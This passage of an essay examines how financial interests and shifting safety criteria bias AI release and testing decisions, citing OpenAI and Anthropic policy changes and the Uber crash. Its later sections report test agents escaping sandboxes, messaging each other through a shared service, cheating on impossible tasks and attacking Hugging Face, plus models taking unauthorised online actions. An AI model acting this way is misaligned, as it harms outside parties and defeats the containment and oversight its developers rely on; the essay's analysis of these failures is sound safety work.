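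Executives also have a stake in meeting their public forecasts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had recently taken on oversight of product development, said he expected the company to be ready for a listing in 2027. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* also reported that OpenAI was trying to finish raising money before Anthropic went public. Brockman did not promise to release any particular model by then, but a series of late launches could make his forecast harder to meet.

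A promise can also give someone a reason to be cautious. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. After that pledge, he would look bad if he rushed a release, but he would also have a reason to persuade himself that any release he approved had nothing to do with business.

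### The less careful rival

Some people favour a release because they believe, as Anthropic argues, that a pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the document the company filed before selling shares that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

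This belief belongs on the list even though it is not selfish, because it gives people a reason to release a model whatever the tests show. It can also hide a selfish motive. Dana would keep $200,000 by releasing Heron on time, but she could tell herself that she was doing it to protect the public. Staff at every leading company could believe that their competitors are less careful, but this can be true for at most one company.

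The argument may still be right in a particular case, so anyone who uses it should estimate what the delay would change. Suppose another month of tests would cut the chance that Heron causes a disaster from 3% to 1%, but would also raise a less careful rival's chance of taking the lead by 10 percentage points. If the rival's lead would add 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, waiting would remove 2 points of risk and add half a point. The argument for releasing Heron would work only if the delay raised the rival's chance of taking the lead by more than 40 points.

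Although nobody can estimate these numbers well, writing them down makes it harder for an executive to go from "a rival might get ahead" to "we must release this model now" without explaining why a month matters so much. It also helps to ask whether the executive would accept the same argument from a rival defending a hurried launch.

### Interests on the side of caution

Safety staff usually work for the company developing the system and may own shares in it, as their colleagues do, so a delay can cost them money too. But a safety researcher whose reputation rests on her warnings can also have a professional reason to want a delay.

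Giving shares away doesn't always remove the financial interest. Anthropic employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three times as much, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Suppose an employee pledges $1 million of shares and Anthropic adds $3 million, also in shares. If the price fell 5% before the charities sold, they would lose $200,000. If those charities worked on AI safety, their budgets would depend on the success of an AI company.

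Grantmakers who fund safety research may own shares in AI companies, have partners who work there, or hope to work there themselves. They may also have spent years telling donors that AI is dangerous. Researchers who experiment on AI models to make them safer might have to change careers if companies stopped building new models, which gives them a reason to doubt that a long pause is necessary.

Academics often have ties to the industry as well. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those in ethics, had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. The study counted an old grant the same as a current job, so it doesn't show how many had a serious conflict. Hiscott also describes the cynical view that executives warn about AI because they want regulators to see their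 companies as the only ones able to solve the problem.

Independent critics may have no shares to lose, but they have books, donors and predictions to defend. They also pay almost nothing for a needless delay, much as a developer may pay little for harm to strangers. Here is what a short list for Heron might look like, again with invented details:

| Person or company | If the release is three months late | If Heron causes an accident |
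| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana, the reviewer | Loses $200,000 of equity | Loses $2 million in equity and future earnings |
| Product lead | Loses a $150,000 bonus and perhaps a promotion | Loses standing, unless he has already changed jobs |
| Chief executive | Misses a date he gave investors | Loses much of his fortune and perhaps his job |
| Cloud partner | Sells less computing power, but its own model may gain customers | Loses money on its shares, but its own model may gain customers |
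| Safety researcher who asked for the delay | Loses equity but gains influence | Loses equity but looks right |
| Outside critic | Gains influence | Looks right |

### What disclosure does and doesn't do

The simplest way to use the list is to show it to whoever makes the decision, such as the chief executive. But if nearly every reviewer owns shares, learning that one of them, Dana, owns some won't help him much. He needs to know how much she would lose from a delay, whether she gets a launch bonus and when she plans to sell. Even then, he must decide how much to discount her advice.

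People seem to do this badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. They saw the jar briefly from a distance and received advice from other students who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this second arrangement.

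Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict took about $6 off the advice, compared with about $3 for those who did not know. This was too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates ended up slightly higher, at about $18 instead of $17. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned, or may have done so to make up for the discount they expected.

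Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. In later experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who knew about an adviser's interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, partly because refusing would deny the adviser a benefit. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. An AI company could apply this by having a compliance officer, not Dana, tell the chief executive about her shares, and by letting him decide after Dana has left the room.

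Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict altogether. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down, so that they could report having none. A reviewer can't easily refuse the shares that make up much of her pay, but she might refuse a launch bonus if she knew her colleagues would hear about it. Sah also found in 2019 that disclosure could make advice less biased where professionals had strong norms of putting clients first. None of these experiments took place in an AI company, where a reviewer's client might be her employer or the public.

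### Recusal, divestment and limits on equity

A company can go further and recuse people who have an interest, meaning it keeps them out of the decision. If Anthropic recused everyone who owned its shares, almost nobody would be left to review a model. Recusal is more practical for interests that only a few people have, such as receiving a launch bonus, having led the model's training or reporting to the manager who runs the product.

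Divestment means getting rid of the interest, usually by selling the shares. Anthropic's selling rules would stop most reviewers from doing this quickly, and OpenAI's staff generally have to wait for a company-approved sale. Either company could instead pay a few reviewers in cash, or swap their shares for a fund that owns many companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and Augment describes the trust's five members as financially disinterested. Anthropic evidently accepts that some of the people who oversee it should have no financial stake in it.

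A company can also change when equity pays out. Suppose Dana can't sell for two years, and by then a three-month delay lowers the company's value by only 1% instead of 5%. The delay would cost her $40,000 instead of $200,000. If an accident would still cost her $2 million, the highest accident risk she could accept to avoid the delay, judging only by her finances, falls from 10% to 2%. This works only if the accident happens and becomes public before she sells.

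A cap changes Dana's incentives more sharply. If she can never receive more than $3 million from her $4 million of shares, a 5% fall costs her nothing, because the shares are still worth $3.8 million. A 40% fall after an accident leaves her with $2.4 million, so she loses $600,000 in equity as well as the $400,000 in future earnings. She is now better off financially if she waits whenever there is any chance of an accident, which might make her too cautious. A cap of $10 million would have no effect on her, because her shares are worth less than that.

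All of these remedies could exclude the people who know most about the system. Recusal excludes them directly, while divestment and caps could drive skilled reviewers to a rival that pays them in full. People willing to give up valuable shares may also be unusually worried about AI, so the company could replace one bias with another.

A company can keep much of that knowledge by letting builders give evidence and answer questions but not vote. The engineer who trained Heron could explain the six crashed tasks to a reviewer with no shares, who would decide whether to rerun them. But the reviewer would still depend on the engineer to mention the crashes.

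## Setting the bar before the results come in

A company that cannot exclude everyone with a stake in a release decision can still set a release criterion, a condition the system must meet to be released, before testing begins. This settles part of the decision before anyone knows which answer will suit them.

Ambiguous evidence leaves the most room for wishful judgement, and a batch of AI test results is usually ambiguous. Suppose a company runs five tests on a dangerous model, each with a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the company chooses beforehand which test counts, it will wrongly clear the model 20% of the time. If it looks at all five results before deciding which test was the most realistic, it will have at least one pass to choose from about 67% of the time, assuming the tests' errors are independent. The team can choose a passing test without lying, because a good engineer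 can find merit in almost any test.

The company could instead let a single alarm block the release, which would catch nearly every dangerous model but hold back more of the safe ones. It is easier to argue honestly about which rule is better before anyone knows which one would let the model through.

A criterion can still reflect the motives of the people who write it. A product lead who knows the previous model's score can roughly predict Heron's, and if he expects it to solve about 15 of the 50 hacking tasks, he will happily accept a limit of 20. So the company should set the limit as early as it can and give the job to somebody without a launch bonus.

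### What makes a criterion binding

Heron's criterion was that the model must solve fewer than 20 of the 50 tasks. This condition is measurable and names a test, but it doesn't specify what the company must do if Heron solves 22, so an executive could release the model anyway and promise to add protections later. It also has no rule for counting a crash or for changing the limit, so the executive could raise the limit to 25.

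The central standard in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a more basic problem. A model that could make existing dangers significantly worse is rated "High" and needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the same words would fit any level of danger.

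The framework also tells staff to choose a measure and a threshold for each safeguard, so precise numbers may exist inside the company. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explained why the company thought its Astra model was ready for release, didn't give the scores the model needed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would also have released Astra at 85%.

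Suppose Heron's company starts with a similar standard: "Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk that criminals use Heron for hacking." It might rewrite it like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | New wording |
| --- | --- |
| Condition | Heron helps with no more than 8 of 400 disguised requests to break into a protected system. |
| Test | The security team writes the requests by 1 March and hides them from the people who train Heron. It runs them on the exact version that the company plans to release. Two outside experts mark the answers. A crash counts as help until someone reruns the request. |
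| Consequence | If Heron helps with more than 8, the company does not release it. The company may improve the safeguards and try again with 400 new requests. |
| Changes | Once testing starts, a looser criterion applies only to the next model. The company publishes the old wording, the new wording and its reasons. |

The number of requests matters as much as the limit. If the company used 100 requests and allowed 2 failures, a model whose true rate of helping was 5% would pass by luck about 12% of the time. With 400 requests and 8 allowed failures, it would pass about 0.2% of the time.

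A precise criterion can still be a bad one. A model that helps with 2% of requests is less safe than it sounds, because a criminal who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting help at least once. The company might need a lower limit, or a rule that suspends accounts after several refusals. A critic can at least work this out from the new wording, which she couldn't have done from the old one.

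### What happened when heart researchers had to commit themselves

More evidence about advance commitments comes from medicine than from AI. A clinical trial may measure several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and the researchers treat one as the primary outcome, the main test of whether the treatment works. If they choose it after seeing the data, they can pick whichever result looks best. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers must name their primary outcome in advance.

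*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

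Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have chosen their primary outcome at the end, they might have presented almost half of the trials as successes, not far from the earlier 57%. This is the best reason to think that registration made a difference.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. New treatments would look worse if later trials had compared them with effective drugs instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Drug companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, but their support should have led to more positive results. Hiding failures should also have made published results more positive, and researchers publish nearly all trials of this size anyway.

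Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become directly involved in most of the trials, and it may have favoured questions whose answers were in doubt. Since every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop.

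The study also counts a trial as registered if registration came any time before publication, even long after the trial began. Eighteen of the 25 later trials started before 2000, so some researchers may have named their primary outcome partway through the trial.

Positive results can become rarer without a new registration rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* examined 35 fertility trials in leading medical journals, published years after many major journals began requiring registration. Three of the five trials from 2010 to 2015 found no significant effect, compared with nine of the twelve from 2021 to 2025. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to attribute the whole drop among the heart trials to registration.

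The evidence makes it plausible that naming a test in advance would also help AI companies. A drug researcher usually hopes to find an effect, while a team testing whether Heron can hack hopes to find none, but being free to choose among tests afterwards would help either of them get the result they hope for. A more important difference is that the medical registry is public and the researchers don't run it. An AI company that keeps its criteria in its own files can change them without anybody outside noticing.

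### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their general frameworks, so outsiders can see some of the changes. OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework "a living document". It published the second version on 15 April 2025, a day before releasing its o3 and o4-mini models.

In one update, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the framework, OpenAI reasoned that such a release could greatly increase the danger in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support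 that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its conditions are stricter than the announcement's short wording suggests, but OpenAI decides whether it has met most of them. In an invented example, a rival's careless release adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 1 more. That 1 point is as much extra risk as it was before the rival acted, even if it may not look meaningful next to 10. If five companies each dismissed 1 point for this reason, together they would add 5.

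OpenAI made the change before any of its models had reached the level where the clause would matter, so it didn't need the clause for that week's launch. It wrote in the same document that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

### A standard that arrived with the model

The framework also had a higher level, "Critical", for models that could create a new kind of severe threat. If a model reached this level in cybersecurity, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

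On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, described the safeguards such a model required, and said that Astra's were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

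Writing a criterion in advance is supposed to remove this weakness. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model, but it was still working out the requirements after Astra's test results came in.

The requirements had real effects. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and many Astra workloads were still on hold. But some training and testing of Astra had continued under the new controls. This was consistent with the promise to halt only if those controls counted as the missing standard, and OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

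### Anthropic's footnote before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. The standard covers protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The old wording explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the model, even one without a foreign government's backing.

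In its public log, Anthropic calls this "a minor revision" and gives no reason for it, though it refers readers to a changelog in the policy. The change may have been sensible, since it is very hard to protect a secret from skilled people whose jobs require access to it, and a company shouldn't claim a level of security it can't provide. But Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under this standard, and the company must have known a lot about its own defences eight days before launch. It could have kept the old wording, said its security fell short of it, and explained why it was releasing the model anyway.

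### The end of the pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

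Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic instead promised to publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It had released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month, and only two weeks before the change it had warned that the threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder to rule out.

Anthropic's main argument was the familiar one about less careful rivals. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that the company also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for.

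Some of the Roadmap's goals are more precise than the old policy. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding, by 1 January 2027, at least as many ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, almost three months early. The goal had a measurable condition and a named test, but it didn't say what would happen to any model's release if Anthropic missed it.

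Anthropic published four more versions by 8 July 2026. Version 3.1 added that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which commits it to nothing. It also clarified that the threshold for automating AI research applies when AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of progress is probably harder, since progress also depends on computing power, although Anthropic said the change didn't significantly affect the policy's substance. Version 3.2 was stricter in one respect, because it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power over the outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

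### Learning or rationalising?

Critics of these changes argue that a bar is worthless if a company moves it whenever it is about to constrain what the company does. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about Anthropic, because it gave up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes Amodei's reply, a list of costly decisions such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are some evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but they don't show that it was right to drop those commitments.

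Defenders of changing the criteria reply that the early ones were guesses. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic found that it had promised to test for a safety margin that its methods couldn't reliably measure. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of how well a model works on its own, and believed the new ones were better. It would have been foolish to keep using worse tests just because they were written down in 2023.

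But the same review also says that Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that the new policy extended the deadline to six months. The company said the extension would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That is a good reason, but a company that had just missed a deadline would be expected to give it anyway.

According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board defended version 3.0 as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. The ropes would be useless if he could untie himself after changing his mind. The comparison works as a defence only if Anthropic learned that it had been wrong to fear its future judgement, or that binding itself was causing some other harm.

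When a company changes a safety bar it had promised to keep, it helps to ask what the company learned. If it found out that a test gave wrong results, it learned something about how dangerous the model is. If it found out instead that its rivals wouldn't pause, it learned that keeping its promise would put it at a greater disadvantage than it had hoped, which may still justify the change but doesn't make the model any safer.

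It also matters who proposed the change. A proposal from a security engineer who gains nothing from the launch deserves more trust than one from the product lead. Anthropic's public log doesn't name the person behind any of its changes, so outsiders can't apply this test. They can often see when a change took place and which way it went:

| Change | What the company already knew | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
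| OpenAI's rival clause, April 2025 | None of its models yet posed severe risks, in its view | Looser |
| Anthropic's insider footnote, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 was eight days from launch | Looser |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | A threshold was becoming harder to rule out | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| OpenAI's training controls, August 2026 | Its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Astra might be Critical | Stricter |
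| Anthropic's training standards, November 2026 | No incident had prompted the change, it said | Stricter |

The footnote ranks worst because it was added just before a launch, loosened the standard, and was not explained in the public log. The November change ranks best. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic raised the standards it must meet before training its next models and delayed that training by at least six weeks. A company loses little by tightening a rule when none of its models is near the limit, but with this change Anthropic lost time against competitors who are often only a few months behind.

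Five changes are too few to prove much. Even if looser and stricter changes were equally likely, three looser ones in a row would happen one time in eight. Early authors may also have been too cautious because they knew so little, in which case honest corrections would mostly loosen the rules.

The argument about rivals would be much weaker if every company had to meet the same criterion. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on what AI systems may do. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect some improvements,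 such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

A company sometimes discovers a real fault in a test after seeing the result. Suppose Heron solves 22 of its 50 tasks, and Dana then argues that five of those tasks are too easy to measure real hacking ability. She may be right, but she probably wouldn't have looked for easy tasks if Heron had solved 15. The company could give all 50 tasks to experts who don't know which ones Heron solved, and let them decide which to remove. If they remove five, the limit should fall from 20 to 18, which keeps it at 40% of the tasks. The company should then publish Heron's result under both versions of the test.

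## Deciding whether a system is ready to be tested

A release criterion depends on a test, and running the test can do harm. To find out whether Heron can break into computers, the company has to switch off the protections that normally make it refuse, then let it try. During the test, the isolation of the test environment may be the only thing keeping Heron out of other people's computers.

Starting a test is a safety decision, but companies have often given it less scrutiny than a release. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released, but covers models it uses internally only "in some cases". Anthropic spent the spring of 2026 strengthening its security, then admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It monitored some high-risk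 tests live, but usually checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

Testing looks like the cautious thing to do. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a hacking test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Hardly anyone at an AI company gains from delaying a test. A product lead and a safety researcher who disagree about releasing a model both want the test to start, because the product lead needs a score to launch the model and the researcher needs one to argue against launching it.

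The company may even save money by skipping a check. Suppose confirming the isolation would cost $50,000 in staff time and delay, and there is a 1% chance that the isolation has a hole, which would lead to $20 million of harm. If the check would find any hole, it would prevent $200,000 of harm on average. But a company that would bear only 10% of that harm expects to lose $20,000 by skipping the check, less than the $50,000 it would spend on it.

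### A test car with one safeguard left

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's experimental software had been driving the car, a modified Volvo, for about 19 minutes. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

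The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. It classified her as several different objects in turn and never predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber did not enable emergency braking while the computer was driving, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Uber told investigators that leaving emergency braking off reduced the potential for erratic behaviour, according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*.

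Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, so preventing a crash depended almost entirely on the operator. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second person might have noticed that the first had stopped watching the road. The board described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. As the software improved, it became harder for one person to stay ready for its failures, and Uber had not adequately recognised this risk.

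The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no proper way to assess risks and lacked staff with a background in safety management. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

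The board did not list a deadline or commercial motive among the causes. Disabling emergency braking made the car less likely to brake unnecessarily but more likely to fail to brake in an emergency. This might have been reasonable if the operator had been a reliable safeguard. Uber needed someone responsible for asking what would happen when she looked away.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available during tests. This required no new technology because the systems had come with the car. The board also recommended that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, require safety self-assessments from companies that were testing automated driving systems or intended to, according to a letter from the agency (NHTSA, 2020).

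### OpenAI's decision to restart

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. This evaluation led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company set up the test and what warnings it had received.

Copies of the models, called agents, worked on separate tasks without direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI wrote that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. In effect, it relied on the agents being unable to use the service to reach the internet or one another.

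OpenAI had evidence against this assumption by late May. An internal team had seen agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

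The service broke down on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. The next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The company rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the public internet again, through a flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, after the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

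It's unclear whether wishful judgement influenced the on-call staff's advice. They knew on 27 June that the agents had gone beyond their task, but their advice let the work continue, and OpenAI did not explain why they gave it. They may have felt reassured once they traced the alert to a hacking test, since such a test is supposed to produce hacking. But they could not tell from the alert's source whether the agents could get out.

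The restart is easier to defend because OpenAI had made repairs first. OpenAI also wrote that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't realize at the time how significant the agents' messages were, which suggests a failure of communication. But the repairs closed only the routes that OpenAI knew about. The agents had just found a new flaw in the service, which should have made others seem more likely. OpenAI's account of the restart doesn't say who approved it.

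OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI regarded the incident as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as of security.

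### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to investigate. Their three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and took no payment from the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that OpenAI had launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, while those already running were communicating and preparing or carrying out the attack.

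The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, yet those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks. If it had removed them before the test, far fewer agents would probably have looked for another way to score.

The investigation focused on the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the period officially began on 26 June, but almost all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned remedies.

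The outside report therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did but very little of why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted future inquiries to examine which training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, and investigators would also need to interview the people who decided to start, continue and restart the tests.

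### An internet connection that nobody checked

Anthropic's three incidents point much more clearly to simple misconfiguration. Its models were attempting hacking exercises in an environment run by Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that neither had known about the open connection.

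There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic saw the connection and explained it away. The company stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing old runs and found signs of internet access. The earliest incident was in April, so the mistake had gone unnoticed for about three months.

But misconfiguration doesn't explain why nobody checked. Anthropic acknowledged that testing every internet route beforehand and watching the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It had relied mainly on one layer of protection, the setup of the environment, much as Uber had relied on its operator.

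The number of runs increased the risk. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 independent runs would have about a 35% chance of causing at least one incident. The actual runs were not independent, since four of the six affected the same organisation. A fault in one exercise can affect every run of it, so checking the setup once can prevent many incidents.

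Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models' alignment. A month later, it gave more weight to the models' behaviour, writing that they may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep treating it as a simulation, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the less flattering explanation, because a company that sells these models has an interest in blaming the setup.

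On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident that a misconfiguration can't explain. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. Checking for an internet connection would not have helped, because the testers already knew about it. They needed a way to stop the model when it went beyond its task.

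### What the pauses changed

Anthropic paused the hacking tests that outside firms ran on its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for attempts that score well. Before resuming, it built a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

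By spring 2026, before the incidents, Anthropic was already creating training tasks faster than it could review them. It stopped changing those tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, for example because they were broken or rewarded cheating. It found that some faulty tasks remained in use even after this work because human reviewers had dismissed valid warnings as false alarms.

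This could be asymmetric scrutiny, since accepting a warning creates work and delay. It could also be the result of fatigue or too many false alarms. To find out, Anthropic could give reviewers a mix of tasks it knows to be faulty or sound and see which kind of mistake they make more often. It has said it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

OpenAI widened its pauses over the summer. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and try to break into them.

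OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under this rule, the staff who responded on 27 June should have stopped the run, because the alert was real. The company is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

A quick decision helps only if the company can carry it out. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output in research runs within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

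OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so the monitoring may do less well against new kinds of behaviour. An alert also reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June, but it made little difference because they let the run continue.

The new controls did not prevent another escape. In September, an agent in a training task reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom reported that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The company was at least willing to stop again two months after the Hugging Face incident, though by then another public failure would have hurt it too.

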